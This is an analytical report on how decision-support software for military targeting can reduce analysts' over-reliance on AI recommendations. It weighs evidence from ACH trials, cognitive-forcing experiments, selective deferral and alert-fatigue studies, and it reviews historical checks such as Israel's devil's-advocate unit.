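The trial may understate the value of ACH. The analysts received a complete list of hypotheses, so the trial could not test whether ACH helps people think of ones they had overlooked, which may be its main benefit. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are much harder, and that they see no reason why ACH should help with those if it fails on an easy one. That is a fair point about weighing evidence but not about thinking of hypotheses. Also, 16 of the 25 analysts in the comparison group drew a matrix without being told to, so that group's work was more structured than its label suggests.

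Many analysts in the ACH group did not follow the method properly. Only 5 of the 25 based their choice solely on inconsistent evidence, as it requires, and 9 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. The trial therefore measured what analysts do after half a day's training, which is what an armed force would get. It is unlikely to have missed a large benefit, since the results are compatible with effects from a 2-point reduction in error to an 11-point increase.

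Simple arithmetic did more for accuracy than ACH. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Some of this gain came from averaging itself, which also brought random numbers closer to the right answer. Software could easily do these calculations for a team of analysts.

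Other experiments also cast doubt on the method. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti and asked whether a gang member or a street artist was responsible. Words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability made the evidence closer to real intelligence. On several tests of whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with the evidence, people using ACH did no better than people who didn't use it. Karvetski and Mandel also report that Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives.

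An experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008) with only 24 participants, which Dhami and colleagues review, is slightly more favourable to ACH. The method reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis, but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. Getting people to use ACH is another problem. In a 2007 study that Dhami and colleagues cite, army intelligence officers resisted it even after training and repeated instructions.

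### Three reports from one informant

A matrix can also make weak evidence look strong, because it gives each report its own row even when several reports repeat the same source. Suppose an analyst thinks a building is as likely to be military as civilian, and receives a report that is three times as likely if the building is military as if it is civilian. The probability that the building is military should rise from 50% to 75%. Three independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 96%, but if all three repeat what one informant said, it should stay at 75%.

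Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment with Irwin in which people using ACH tended to mistakenly rate two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence. When the researchers made the overlap more obvious, people made this mistake more often, perhaps because they copied the pattern of ratings from one row to the next.

This suggests that a "single source" label may not solve the problem. It may be safer for the software to put the three reports in one row and count them once. To do so, it needs a record of where each report came from, but two agencies may have given the same informant different code names. The stakes can be very high. For example, the informant known as Curveball invented claims about Iraqi biological weapons that became a significant part of the case for the 2003 invasion.

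### Evidence without a recommendation

Analysts using ACH have to find and rate the evidence themselves. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which would do more of this work by giving people evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one. He contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which a system gives an answer and then explains why it is right.

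In targeting, an analyst could select "barracks", "school" or "warehouse" for a building and see the evidence for and against each. The software would not suggest a label such as "probable barracks", so the analyst could not just click "accept", which is the easiest way to over-rely on the system.

*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, by Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, compares evaluative AI with judgment-first design. A person who judges first and then sees a recommendation must reconcile two finished analyses, and may be anchored to their own. Evaluative AI presents the machine's evidence while the person is still thinking. However, Holmberg and colleagues note that the person usually has no part in producing that evidence. An analyst may therefore shift their trust from the machine's conclusions to its selection of facts.

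Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Their system calculated a "weight of evidence" for each fact, based on how much more likely the fact is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong than people who received recommendations. They were also slightly more likely to rely too little on the AI when it would have helped them.

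The weight of evidence avoids two of ACH's faults, since it has a precise definition and counts support as well as inconsistency. But people can sometimes infer the recommendation even when the screen leaves it out. If the screen shows six strong pieces of evidence for "barracks" and one weak piece against, most people will know which label the software favors. An experimenter could measure the effect of leaving out the recommendation by showing the same evidence with and without a final label.

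Evidence may also be more useful alongside a recommendation than in place of one. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) studied 32 professional pilots who had to divert a flight to another airport. A system that helped them gather and assess information throughout the decision encouraged them to think beyond what the system covered. They decided faster when they had both this support and recommendations. Pilots resemble officers in dynamic targeting more closely than online volunteers do, though no opponent is trying to mislead the crew during a diversion.

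### Questions and defeaters

A reflection machine asks the user questions about a recommendation without offering its own answer. Haselager and colleagues developed the idea for doctors. The software might point out that a patient is unusual, or ask which less likely diagnosis the doctor has ruled out. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that it could also work in military decision support. They would ask the questions at particular points in a surveillance or targeting mission, where someone has the authority and the time to think. They don't intend the questions as another layer of approval, and they accept that reflection may be impossible when a decision has to be made in seconds.

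Jovchevski and colleagues think there is little risk that people will defer to a reflection machine as they do to other software, because questions, unlike recommendations, are not true or false. This seems too optimistic, because a question can still rest on a false assumption. "When did the unit move its vehicles out of the barracks?" makes sense only if there was a unit and the building is a barracks. Even a neutral question directs attention to one doubt and away from others. Designers could reduce the problem by testing whether a question makes sense under every hypothesis on the list.

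To discourage perfunctory answers, Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that a language model could ask unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the user wrote, but they worry that the exchange may become a comfortable routine over time. Their paper argues for the idea but reports no trial. The best experimental support comes from Ghosh and colleagues' writing tasks, where questions about the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced overreliance.

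A defeater is a built-in warning that gives a specific reason to doubt the system's output. Jovchevski and colleagues take the idea from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025), who distinguish two types. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data or the method, such as "The latest image of this building is from 2019." A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as "Children arrive here every weekday morning."

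Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters better suited to countering automation bias because they show users the contrary evidence. In targeting, undercutting defeaters, which give reasons to doubt the basis for a recommendation, may matter just as much. A system can rebut a recommendation only if it has contrary evidence, and it may have none when its data are out of date, as they probably were before the strike on the school in Minab. It can still calculate how old the data are and show their age as a reason for doubt.

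Whether showing alternative hypotheses or missing evidence works depends on why people follow wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Displaying the evidence should help the first group but may not help the second. In a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, three quarters of these pilots shut the engine down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

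Jovchevski and colleagues also cite the US Army's Patriot missile batteries, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. They say the operators had noticed that some displays were wrong but still followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats. A general sign that a system is unreliable may be too vague to act on. A message that the aircraft was where a friendly flight should be would have given the operators something specific to check.

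### The displays that followed the loss of Iran Air 655

The US Navy began working on this problem after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the crew unconsciously distorting data to fit the attack they expected may have played a major part.

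The Navy then set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers built an experimental console for a ship's captain and the officer directing the ship's weapons. One panel listed the evidence that an aircraft or vessel was a threat, the evidence that it was not, and the assumptions needed to hold each view. For flight 655, "climbing" and "inside a civilian air corridor" would have appeared among the evidence that the aircraft was not a threat.

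Susan Hutchins and her colleagues reported in 1996 that the console helped officers in simulated encounters. Officers using it identified more of the critical contacts early, spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. This evidence is encouraging because it comes from experienced officers working under time pressure. But the console had several other panels, including one that showed each contact's track over time, so the gains may have had little to do with the lists of evidence. Acting sooner against real threats is also a different skill from recognizing an airliner and holding fire.

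Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and their colleagues trained naval officers to do the same thing without a special screen. An officer built a story that explained what an unknown aircraft was doing, looked for facts that did not fit, and judged how many assumptions it took to explain them away. The officer also made a plan in case the story was wrong. In one exercise, the instructor asked officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be false, and to explain how that could be. If they found an explanation, the instructor said the crystal ball had ruled that out too.

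Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations than untrained ones. These are improvements in how people think, but they don't guarantee better answers, as the British trial of ACH illustrates. One clear advantage of the training over ACH is that officers can use it while an aircraft is approaching. They start with the explanation they already have and look for problems with it, instead of filling in a matrix.

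In a later naval study, which Dhami and colleagues describe in one line, Cook and Smallman (2008) found that graphical displays of the evidence reduced the attention personnel gave to facts that confirmed their view. This suggests that layout matters, but the change is an improvement only if people were giving those facts too much attention.

### "Looked and found nothing" and "not looked"

Lists of evidence leave out observations that nobody made. Suppose analysts think a building is 80% likely to be military. Recent images would have a 70% chance of showing military vehicles if the building is military, but only a 5% chance if it has become civilian.

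Out of 100 such buildings, 80 are military and 20 civilian. A search of the images finds vehicles at 56 of the military buildings and 1 of the civilian ones. It finds none at the other 43, of which 24 are military and 19 civilian. When a search finds nothing, the probability that the building is military is therefore 24/43, or about 56%:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.56

If nobody has searched, there is no new information and the estimate stays at 80%. In both cases the file contains no images of vehicles.

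| What happened | Probability that the building is military |
|---|---|
| Nobody searched | 80% |
| A search with a clear view found no vehicles | 56% |
| A search found no vehicles, but cloud hid half the site | 73% |
| A search found vehicles | 98% |

The third row assumes that the cloud halves the chance of seeing vehicles at either type of building. It shows why the display needs to show both a tick beside "imagery searched" and how likely the search was to find vehicles if they were there.

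These differences can change whether a reviewer should approve a strike. Suppose wrongly accepting a recommendation is three times as bad as wrongly refusing one (*k* = 3). By the first section's rule, a reviewer should then refuse any recommendation with more than a 25% risk of being wrong. A reviewer who sees "80% military" would approve the strike, since the risk of error is 20%. After a clear search that found nothing, the risk is 44% and the reviewer should refuse. If the screen still showed 80%, the reviewer would approve the strike, even though nearly half of such buildings would be civilian.

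If *k* is 9, the limit is 10%, and the reviewer should refuse at 80% as well. Only a search that finds vehicles, and so reduces the risk to about 2%, would justify approval. The note that nobody has searched would then be the most useful item on the screen, because the reviewer would know from it to ask for a search.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) handles missing evidence badly. On its scale, 0 means "neutral or not applicable", so an analyst who adds a row for vehicles before anyone has searched for them would probably enter 0 under every hypothesis. The row then looks like evidence that doesn't matter, which the analyst is supposed to delete in the fourth step. A separate mark for "unknown" would prevent this.

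The difference between finding nothing and not looking can be even harder to see in prose than in a matrix. "There is no sign of civilian use" could mean that an analyst studied a month of images or that nobody opened them. A language model summarising a file could easily produce that sentence in either case. A designer could require every statement of absence to come with a record of who looked, when and at what, and have the software write "not checked" if there is no record.

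The result depends on the 0.7 and the 0.05, which someone has to estimate. If the unit usually parks under cover, so that images would show its vehicles only 30% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the estimate to 75%, not 56%. With the original figures, two independent searches without a sighting would reduce the probability to about 29%. But two images taken an hour apart are hardly independent, because if the vehicles were away on exercise for the first, they were probably away for the second.

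### Gaps nobody expected and flags nobody reads

Software can flag a missing observation only if someone has programmed it to check for that observation. A designer who lists the usual signs of a barracks might include vehicles, guards and antennas. If nobody adds "children in the yard", the display won't show that this check is missing, and an analyst who sees every item ticked may think the work is done. A language model could suggest what to look for in each case, but it may miss the same things as the system that made the recommendation.

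Flags for old data are more robust because every observation has a date. But the software has to use that date, not the date the record was last edited. If a clerk updated a building's record last month, the observation behind it may still be ten years old. A sensible age limit also depends on what was observed, because a photograph of a bridge may be good for years and one of a mobile launcher for less than an hour.

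A cautious designer might respond by flagging everything, but people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In a 2006 review of software for prescribing drugs, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct, but doing so repeatedly forms a habit that persists when an alert is right.

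Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the display flags old imagery in 95% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. It would flag about 900 recommendations, and 5.3% of those would be wrong, compared with 5% overall. Reviewers who ignored the flag would miss almost no useful information, and they would learn to ignore it wherever it appeared.

Flags also take time to read. In the first section's example of 20 reviewers and 5,000 targets a day, each target got less than three minutes. Reading six flags at half a minute each would use all of that time, leaving none to examine the building.

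La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, warn that too many interventions cause frustration and habituation. They also doubt that designs tested on one person with one machine will work unchanged in a large organisation. For example, an analyst may see the flag "imagery not searched" on the screen but write only "assessed as a barracks" in the report. If the report omits the flag, the commander can't know about the gap, just as a commander can't choose an option that the staff removed earlier. Every later document that repeats the finding would have to include the flag.

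A system can withhold its recommendation when the evidence is too thin, instead of showing more flags. La Rosa and Beretta describe "cautious" designs that do this, or that offer several options with a confidence score for each. They note that the system has to estimate its own confidence and may do so badly.

A designer could also show only those flags that might change the decision. In the vehicle example, a search could turn an approval into a refusal, or the reverse, for any *k* between about 1.3 and 56, so the flag is worth showing for most strikes that risk civilian lives. A missing photograph of the back gate might move the estimate only from 80% to 79%, so that flag could stay in a menu. None of the experiments described here has tested such a rule. Its weakness is that the software would rank the gaps using its own assessment of the building, so it could rank low an observation that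 would have shown the assessment to be wrong.

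## What the designs cost in time and in correct advice refused

All three kinds of design take up some of a reviewer's time. They can also lead reviewers to refuse correct advice, or irritate them so much that they stop engaging with the design. Experiments have measured some of these effects better than others. The best figures on time come from online puzzles, where judging first under time pressure added 14 seconds to each decision, reduced overreliance and left accuracy about the same. The meal experiment suggests that forcing would make people refuse enough correct advice to lower total accuracy with any system that is right more than about 80% of the time.

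### Judging first against the clock

Buçinca and colleagues did not report how long people took with each interface in the meal experiment. In studies that did, the effect ranged from no extra time for veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional decision first to twice the time for investors who wrote out their reasoning. Neither study put people under time pressure.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In the larger one, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary sick aliens. They had to work out the best medicine from the symptoms and list of rules given for each alien. A simulated AI recommended the best one 60% of the time, a second-best one that also worked 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

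Participants saw the recommendation at once, after answering, or not at all. Some of each group worked with two clocks on the screen. One counted down the 20 minutes, and the other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could keep working. The accuracy score in the table gives half a point for the second-best medicine.

| | Time per alien | Accuracy score | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
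|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, no AI | 86 seconds | 66% | – |
| No clock, advice first | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
| No clock, judgment first | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Clock, no AI | 44 seconds | 51% | – |
| Clock, advice first | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Clock, judgment first | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

Without the clock, the differences between advice first and judgment first could be due to chance. With it, judging first took 14 seconds longer and reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points, and both differences were significant. Forcing therefore still helped when the clock was running. It seems to have helped more than it did without one, because time pressure greatly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice first. (In the Pennsylvania experiments, a 30-second limit had no such effect.)

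However, accuracy did not improve significantly. At these speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with advice first and 22 with judgment first, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would see about a quarter less work and no significant gain.

Accuracy hardly changed even though people followed much less bad advice. Faulty advice came up in 40% of cases, so a 15-point drop in following it affects 6 cases in 100. If people had found the best medicine in all 6, the score would have risen by 4 or 5 points instead of 2. The difference could be chance, or people may have made other mistakes or refused some correct advice. Swaroop and colleagues did not report refusals of correct advice separately.

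Their first experiment, with 159 people, switched the clock on and off every five minutes. Judging first took 17 seconds longer whether the clock was on or off. The clock did not significantly increase overreliance this time, possibly because people who had worked against it kept hurrying after it disappeared. If analysts do the same, those who have spent a month on dynamic targets may then rush deliberate ones.

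The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cao and colleagues shortened either the time people had to give a first answer or the time they had to revise it. Less time to revise usually reduced reliance on the AI, while less time for the first answer had no consistent effect. Cutting revision time may therefore lead analysts to keep their own answers whether or not the AI's are better.

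More recent research on time pressure has looked at reliance on AI without testing ways to reduce it. For example, a 2025 study by Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at Microsoft, described in Communications of the ACM, asked people about their own thinking when they used AI. Participants relied on AI more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject.

Judging first would probably take longer in intelligence work than it did in the alien puzzles. Participants had everything they needed on one screen, including an explanation that was easy to check. An analyst who has to open intercepts and old imagery before forming a view could need many minutes.

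### Time to look without withholding the advice

Extra time can also help people who have already seen the recommendation. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. The researchers planted errors by reversing eight of the AI's correct predictions.

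People rejected the planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Nobody withheld the advice in this experiment, so the result partly supports the objection that forced judgment works simply by making people spend longer on a case. But no group had to judge before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether forced judgment or extra time alone catches more errors per second. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 15 extra seconds could have raised the rejection rate by anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

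The extra time did not seem to make people refuse more advice in general. They rejected about 10% of the AI's other predictions however long they had. A quarter of those predictions were wrong, so people missed most of the AI's own errors even with 25 seconds. The planted errors were evidently easier to spot, and a force that tested its analysts only with planted errors could overestimate how much a pause helps.

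### When 30 seconds delays a strike

One forcing design in the meal experiment made people wait 30 seconds for the recommendation. Maven's reported daily total was 1,000 recommendations before it gained language models and 5,000 after. A 30-second wait for each would add 8.3 reviewer-hours a day at the lower volume and 41.7 at the higher one. The 14 seconds from the alien experiment would add 3.9 and 19.4 hours. The figures for the 30-second wait are upper limits, because reviewers might have spent that time studying the image anyway.

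The added hours delay strikes only if review is the bottleneck. The 20 reviewers in the first section's example, each working a 12-hour shift, have a combined 240 hours. If a review takes two minutes, 5,000 reviews take 167 hours without the wait and 208 with it. The team can still finish within the shift, and if targets arrive at a steady rate, each one leaves review about half a minute later.

If a review already takes all of the 2 minutes and 53 seconds available per target, the same wait means the team gets through about 4,260 targets instead of 5,000. The other 740 are left for the next shift, which has its own 5,000 to review. The force would have to add four reviewers, shorten the reviews or send fewer targets for human review.

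Half a minute of review can matter for a single target if everything else is waiting for it. It makes no difference to a deliberate strike planned for the next morning. In dynamic targeting, it causes no delay if a drone needs ten minutes to arrive and staff send it while the analyst is still deciding. But if the drone is already overhead and its crew is waiting for an identification, every second of review delays the strike by a second.

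### How often the AI must be wrong for forcing to pay

The designs also lead people to refuse some correct advice. Buçinca and colleagues did not publish accuracy on the questions the AI got right, but by the earlier rough estimate, forcing lowered it by about 5 points, from 72% to 67%. On the questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points. If *p* is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing raises total accuracy only if 19*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 21%.

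Most armed forces would presumably want a system that errs less often than that. Forcing can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than refusing a right one. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 recommendations. Its last column shows how many times worse accepting a wrong recommendation must be than refusing a right one (*k* in the first section) for forcing to break even.

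| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Extra wrong ones caught | Extra right ones refused | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8 | 49 | 13 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 19 | 45 | 2.4 |
| 21% | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 37.5 | 0.8 |

At a 5% error rate, forcing pays only if a wrongful acceptance is at least five times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

These break-even points are rough. Nobody tested whether the 5-point loss could be due to chance, and the averages behind it are statistically adjusted and rounded. If forcing's effect on overall accuracy were 2 points higher or lower, which is well within the margin of error, the loss would be about 2 or 8 points and the break-even error rate about 11% or 29%. The table also assumes that people catch the same share of errors however rare errors are. They may catch a smaller share with a reliable system, because they have more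 reason to stop checking.

Refusals also take time. If each refused target is reviewed again for ten minutes, the 57 extra refusals per 1,000 recommendations at a 5% error rate add 9.5 hours of work, more than the 30-second wait adds.

Questions about an AI's assumptions may lead people to refuse less correct advice than other designs do. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the group that answered such questions had the lowest rates of both rejecting sound drafts and accepting faulty ones (overreliance). But neither rate differed significantly from the rate in the group that answered no questions. The only significant difference in overreliance was between the group asked about assumptions and the group asked what-if questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that questions about assumptions work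 better than what-if questions against overreliance, but weak evidence that either kind works better than no questions.

An adjusted analysis in the same paper even gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no questions. It also reverses which tasks people found harder to judge, so a coding error is the most likely explanation.

### Forcing only some decisions

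A military could avoid much of the delay, and many of the refusals of correct advice, by using forcing only on selected recommendations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the system marks 200 as uncertain, including 30 of the wrong ones. At the meal experiment's rates, using forcing on only those 200 would lead people to catch about 6 extra errors and refuse 8.5 good recommendations, compared with 9.5 and 47.5 if it were used on all 1,000. A 30-second wait for each would take 1.7 hours in total instead of 8.3, and the break-even *k* would fall from 5 to 1.5.

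The result depends on what triggers the forcing. Each of the obvious triggers has a blind spot.

| Trigger | The software asks for a judgment first when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Planners expect serious civilian harm | A school listed as an empty barracks |
| Uncertainty | The system has low confidence in its answer | A confident wrong answer |
| Disagreement | An analyst or a second model gives a different answer | A mistake that both make |

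A stakes trigger can work even when the system does not flag its own errors, but it relies on an estimate of civilian harm, which can be wrong if the target is misidentified. If the database lists a school as a barracks, for example, planners may expect no children there. A disagreement trigger can catch an error made with high confidence, but comparing the system's answer with an analyst's requires the analyst to judge every case first, so it saves time only on the recheck. Using a second model instead of an analyst is quicker, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

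Most research has focused on uncertainty, which software can calculate easily. In the "selective friction" design of *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the user always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag appears when uncertainty is high. The design assumes that the system's uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that predictions rated 70% likely are right about 70% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, and recommends also showing people evidence that could reveal such errors.

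Rastogi and colleagues tested an uncertainty trigger in a second experiment with 479 people. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Others had 17.5 seconds for every decision, or either 10 or 25 seconds at random. Total accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, and 61.9% for people working without AI.

The trigger did help in one case, when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People were then right 43.8% of the time if the software gave them longer and told them that the AI was unsure, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI, including people who got the longer time without being told why. No group saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so the message may explain most of the improvement.

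People had only the short time on the cases where the AI was confident but wrong. The AI was right on 60% of the 40 predictions overall and on 70% of the 20 it was confident about, so 6 of its 16 errors were confident ones. More time might not have helped much on those 6 cases. People working without AI had the full 25 seconds and got only 29.8% of them right, compared with 61.8% of the other 10 cases the AI got wrong.

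Selective forcing can also change how people treat the cases it doesn't apply to. When people got a long time only for predictions the AI was less confident in, and weren't told why, they agreed with its confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the other timed groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that this timing made the AI look worse than it was.

Swaroop and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. One group always saw the advice first, while another sometimes saw it first, sometimes saw it after answering and sometimes got none. When the advice came first and was wrong, the mixed-format group relied on it more. This effect disappeared under time pressure. The software chose the format at random, so seeing the advice first did not indicate that it was sound. If the format depended on confidence, analysts could reasonably take advice shown first as more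 likely to be sound, and might check those cases even less.

Software can also adapt to the person. In an exploratory analysis of the alien experiment, people who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 70% on hard puzzles when they judged first under time pressure, compared with 55% when they saw the advice first. Other people gained little. That comparison rests on roughly two dozen people, but how much someone over-relied in the first ten minutes predicted how much they over-relied in the next ten. A system could therefore adjust the amount of forcing to an analyst's early decisions, provided it had data on which early recommendations were wrong.

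### Withholding doubtful advice altogether

Software can also hide a doubtful recommendation instead of requiring the user to make a judgment first. Noti and Chen, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, trained a program to show advice only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person. Overall accuracy improved in predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which may have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. For the conditions the AI diagnosed wrongly, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% with it. When the software hid the wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you", their accuracy partly recovered.

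But clinicians who saw this message left significantly more patients untreated for a condition they had than clinicians working without AI did. They seem to have taken the AI's lack of an answer as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their work.

An analyst might similarly read "no identification offered" as "probably nothing there". That reading would protect civilians when the analyst is deciding whether to strike a building, but it could get a ship's crew killed when the analyst is deciding whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

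The researchers in the trial also knew the true diagnoses, so the software hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were right. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would miss some errors made with high confidence and hide more correct advice. Jabbour and colleagues' figures are therefore closer to a best case than a forecast.

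### Dislike and habit

The third drawback is that users may be less willing to keep using a design. In the meal experiment, people rated the statement "I would like to use this system frequently" at 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for explanations shown at once, a difference that could be due to chance. The interface without AI scored 3.13. Communications of the ACM reports that participants disliked the forcing designs. These ratings don't support a claim that strong, though participants did find the designs significantly more complex.

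Dislike was clearer among people high in need for cognition, the half of the sample that seemed to gain more from forcing. They rated how much they wanted to use the forcing designs at 3.44, compared with 3.75 for immediate explanations, and their trust in the AI's suggestions at 3.56, compared with 3.89. Both differences were significant, while the other half did not show this dislike. A military could therefore meet the most resistance from the analysts whom the design helps most. The lower trust may be justified, since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

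People's reactions also depend on what the design asks them to do. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried writing tasks with and without the questions. Six preferred the questions about assumptions, four the what-if questions, and only one preferred no questions. One participant complained that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

The people who most need a design that makes them question AI may not want it. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, describes a participant who pasted the AI's output word for word when nothing slowed them down, yet rejected any added friction. The study also describes "friction fatigue" and notes that earlier research examined whether to add friction, but not who bears the burden. In targeting, the analyst does the extra work, while most of the benefit goes to people the analyst will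 never meet.

Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in high-stakes fields may accept such designs more readily than consumers, who usually abandon demanding software. This is plausible, but ratings at the end of an experiment can't confirm it, because participants were paid to take part and could not switch the design off. A better measure would be how many analysts still use it properly after several months, when they have a choice or think nobody is checking.

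Analysts may also habituate, giving the first hundred judgments real thought and the next thousand almost none, much as doctors come to override drug alerts. The sessions in these experiments were too short to show this. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes on average, the alien and student experiments about half an hour, and the writing tasks about an hour. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in single-decision tasks, but they knew of no test of it as a defence against manipulation over a long chatbot conversation.

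Practice could also reduce the drawbacks of forcing a first judgment. Analysts might get faster at forming one, or learn which kinds of target the system tends to get wrong. A military force that already checks first judgments against the truth could distinguish this improvement from habituation by timing them as well. Faster judgments that stay accurate would show that the design is taking less time, but if they drift towards guesswork, the design still takes some time and no longer gives much protection.

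## Checks on judgment that armed forces have adopted, kept and dropped

Armed forces have often added checks on judgment after a disaster, and some of those checks have since disappeared. Of the seven described here, the longest-lasting were either required before a strike or easy for commanders to ignore. Before the US military struck the school in Minab, the required reviews were based on an outdated record, and nobody carried out an optional review that might have raised doubts about that record.

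### Israel's unit for arguing the opposite

In the days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate judged an attack unlikely. Its analysts thought that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They therefore believed the Egyptian troops massing along the Suez Canal were on exercise. A lieutenant, Benjamin Siman-Tov, argued in two memos that the exercise was cover for an invasion, but his superior did not pass them on.

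After an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a small review unit to argue against its own assessments. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic from the Talmud for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described how it works in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Experienced officers in the unit criticise the analysts' reports and write papers arguing for different conclusions, which they send straight to the head of the directorate and to senior decision-makers. Any analyst can also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's view. The directorate thus has both critics assigned to disagree and a way for analysts who actually disagree to say so. Laboratory work suggests that the second kind of dissent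 is more useful. The unit takes up a few officers' time, and assessments don't have to wait for its review.

The unit still existed fifty years later. According to Israeli press reports, its head warned more than once in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might start a confrontation. Outsiders cannot easily judge how specific those warnings were. The directorate's leaders still believed that Hamas was deterred, and Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel.

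The unit could write to almost anyone, but nobody had to act on what it wrote. Its warnings were also easy to discount, because officers whose job is to argue the opposite case will warn of war even in peaceful years. Acting on every warning is expensive. In spring 1973 Israel raised its readiness for an attack that did not come, although its intelligence chief had thought war unlikely. Being right made him more credible when he played down the danger that October.

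Authentic dissent did no better in 2023. The New York Times reported that in July an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a plan Israel had obtained for a large invasion. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The analyst believed her warning and had specific evidence for it but, like Siman-Tov, she needed a superior to act on it.

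### The US Army's red-team school

The US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies in 2004, when the war in Iraq was going much worse than its planners had assumed. The school, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, taught officers to question a staff's plans from the inside. Its courses lasted about two to 18 weeks.

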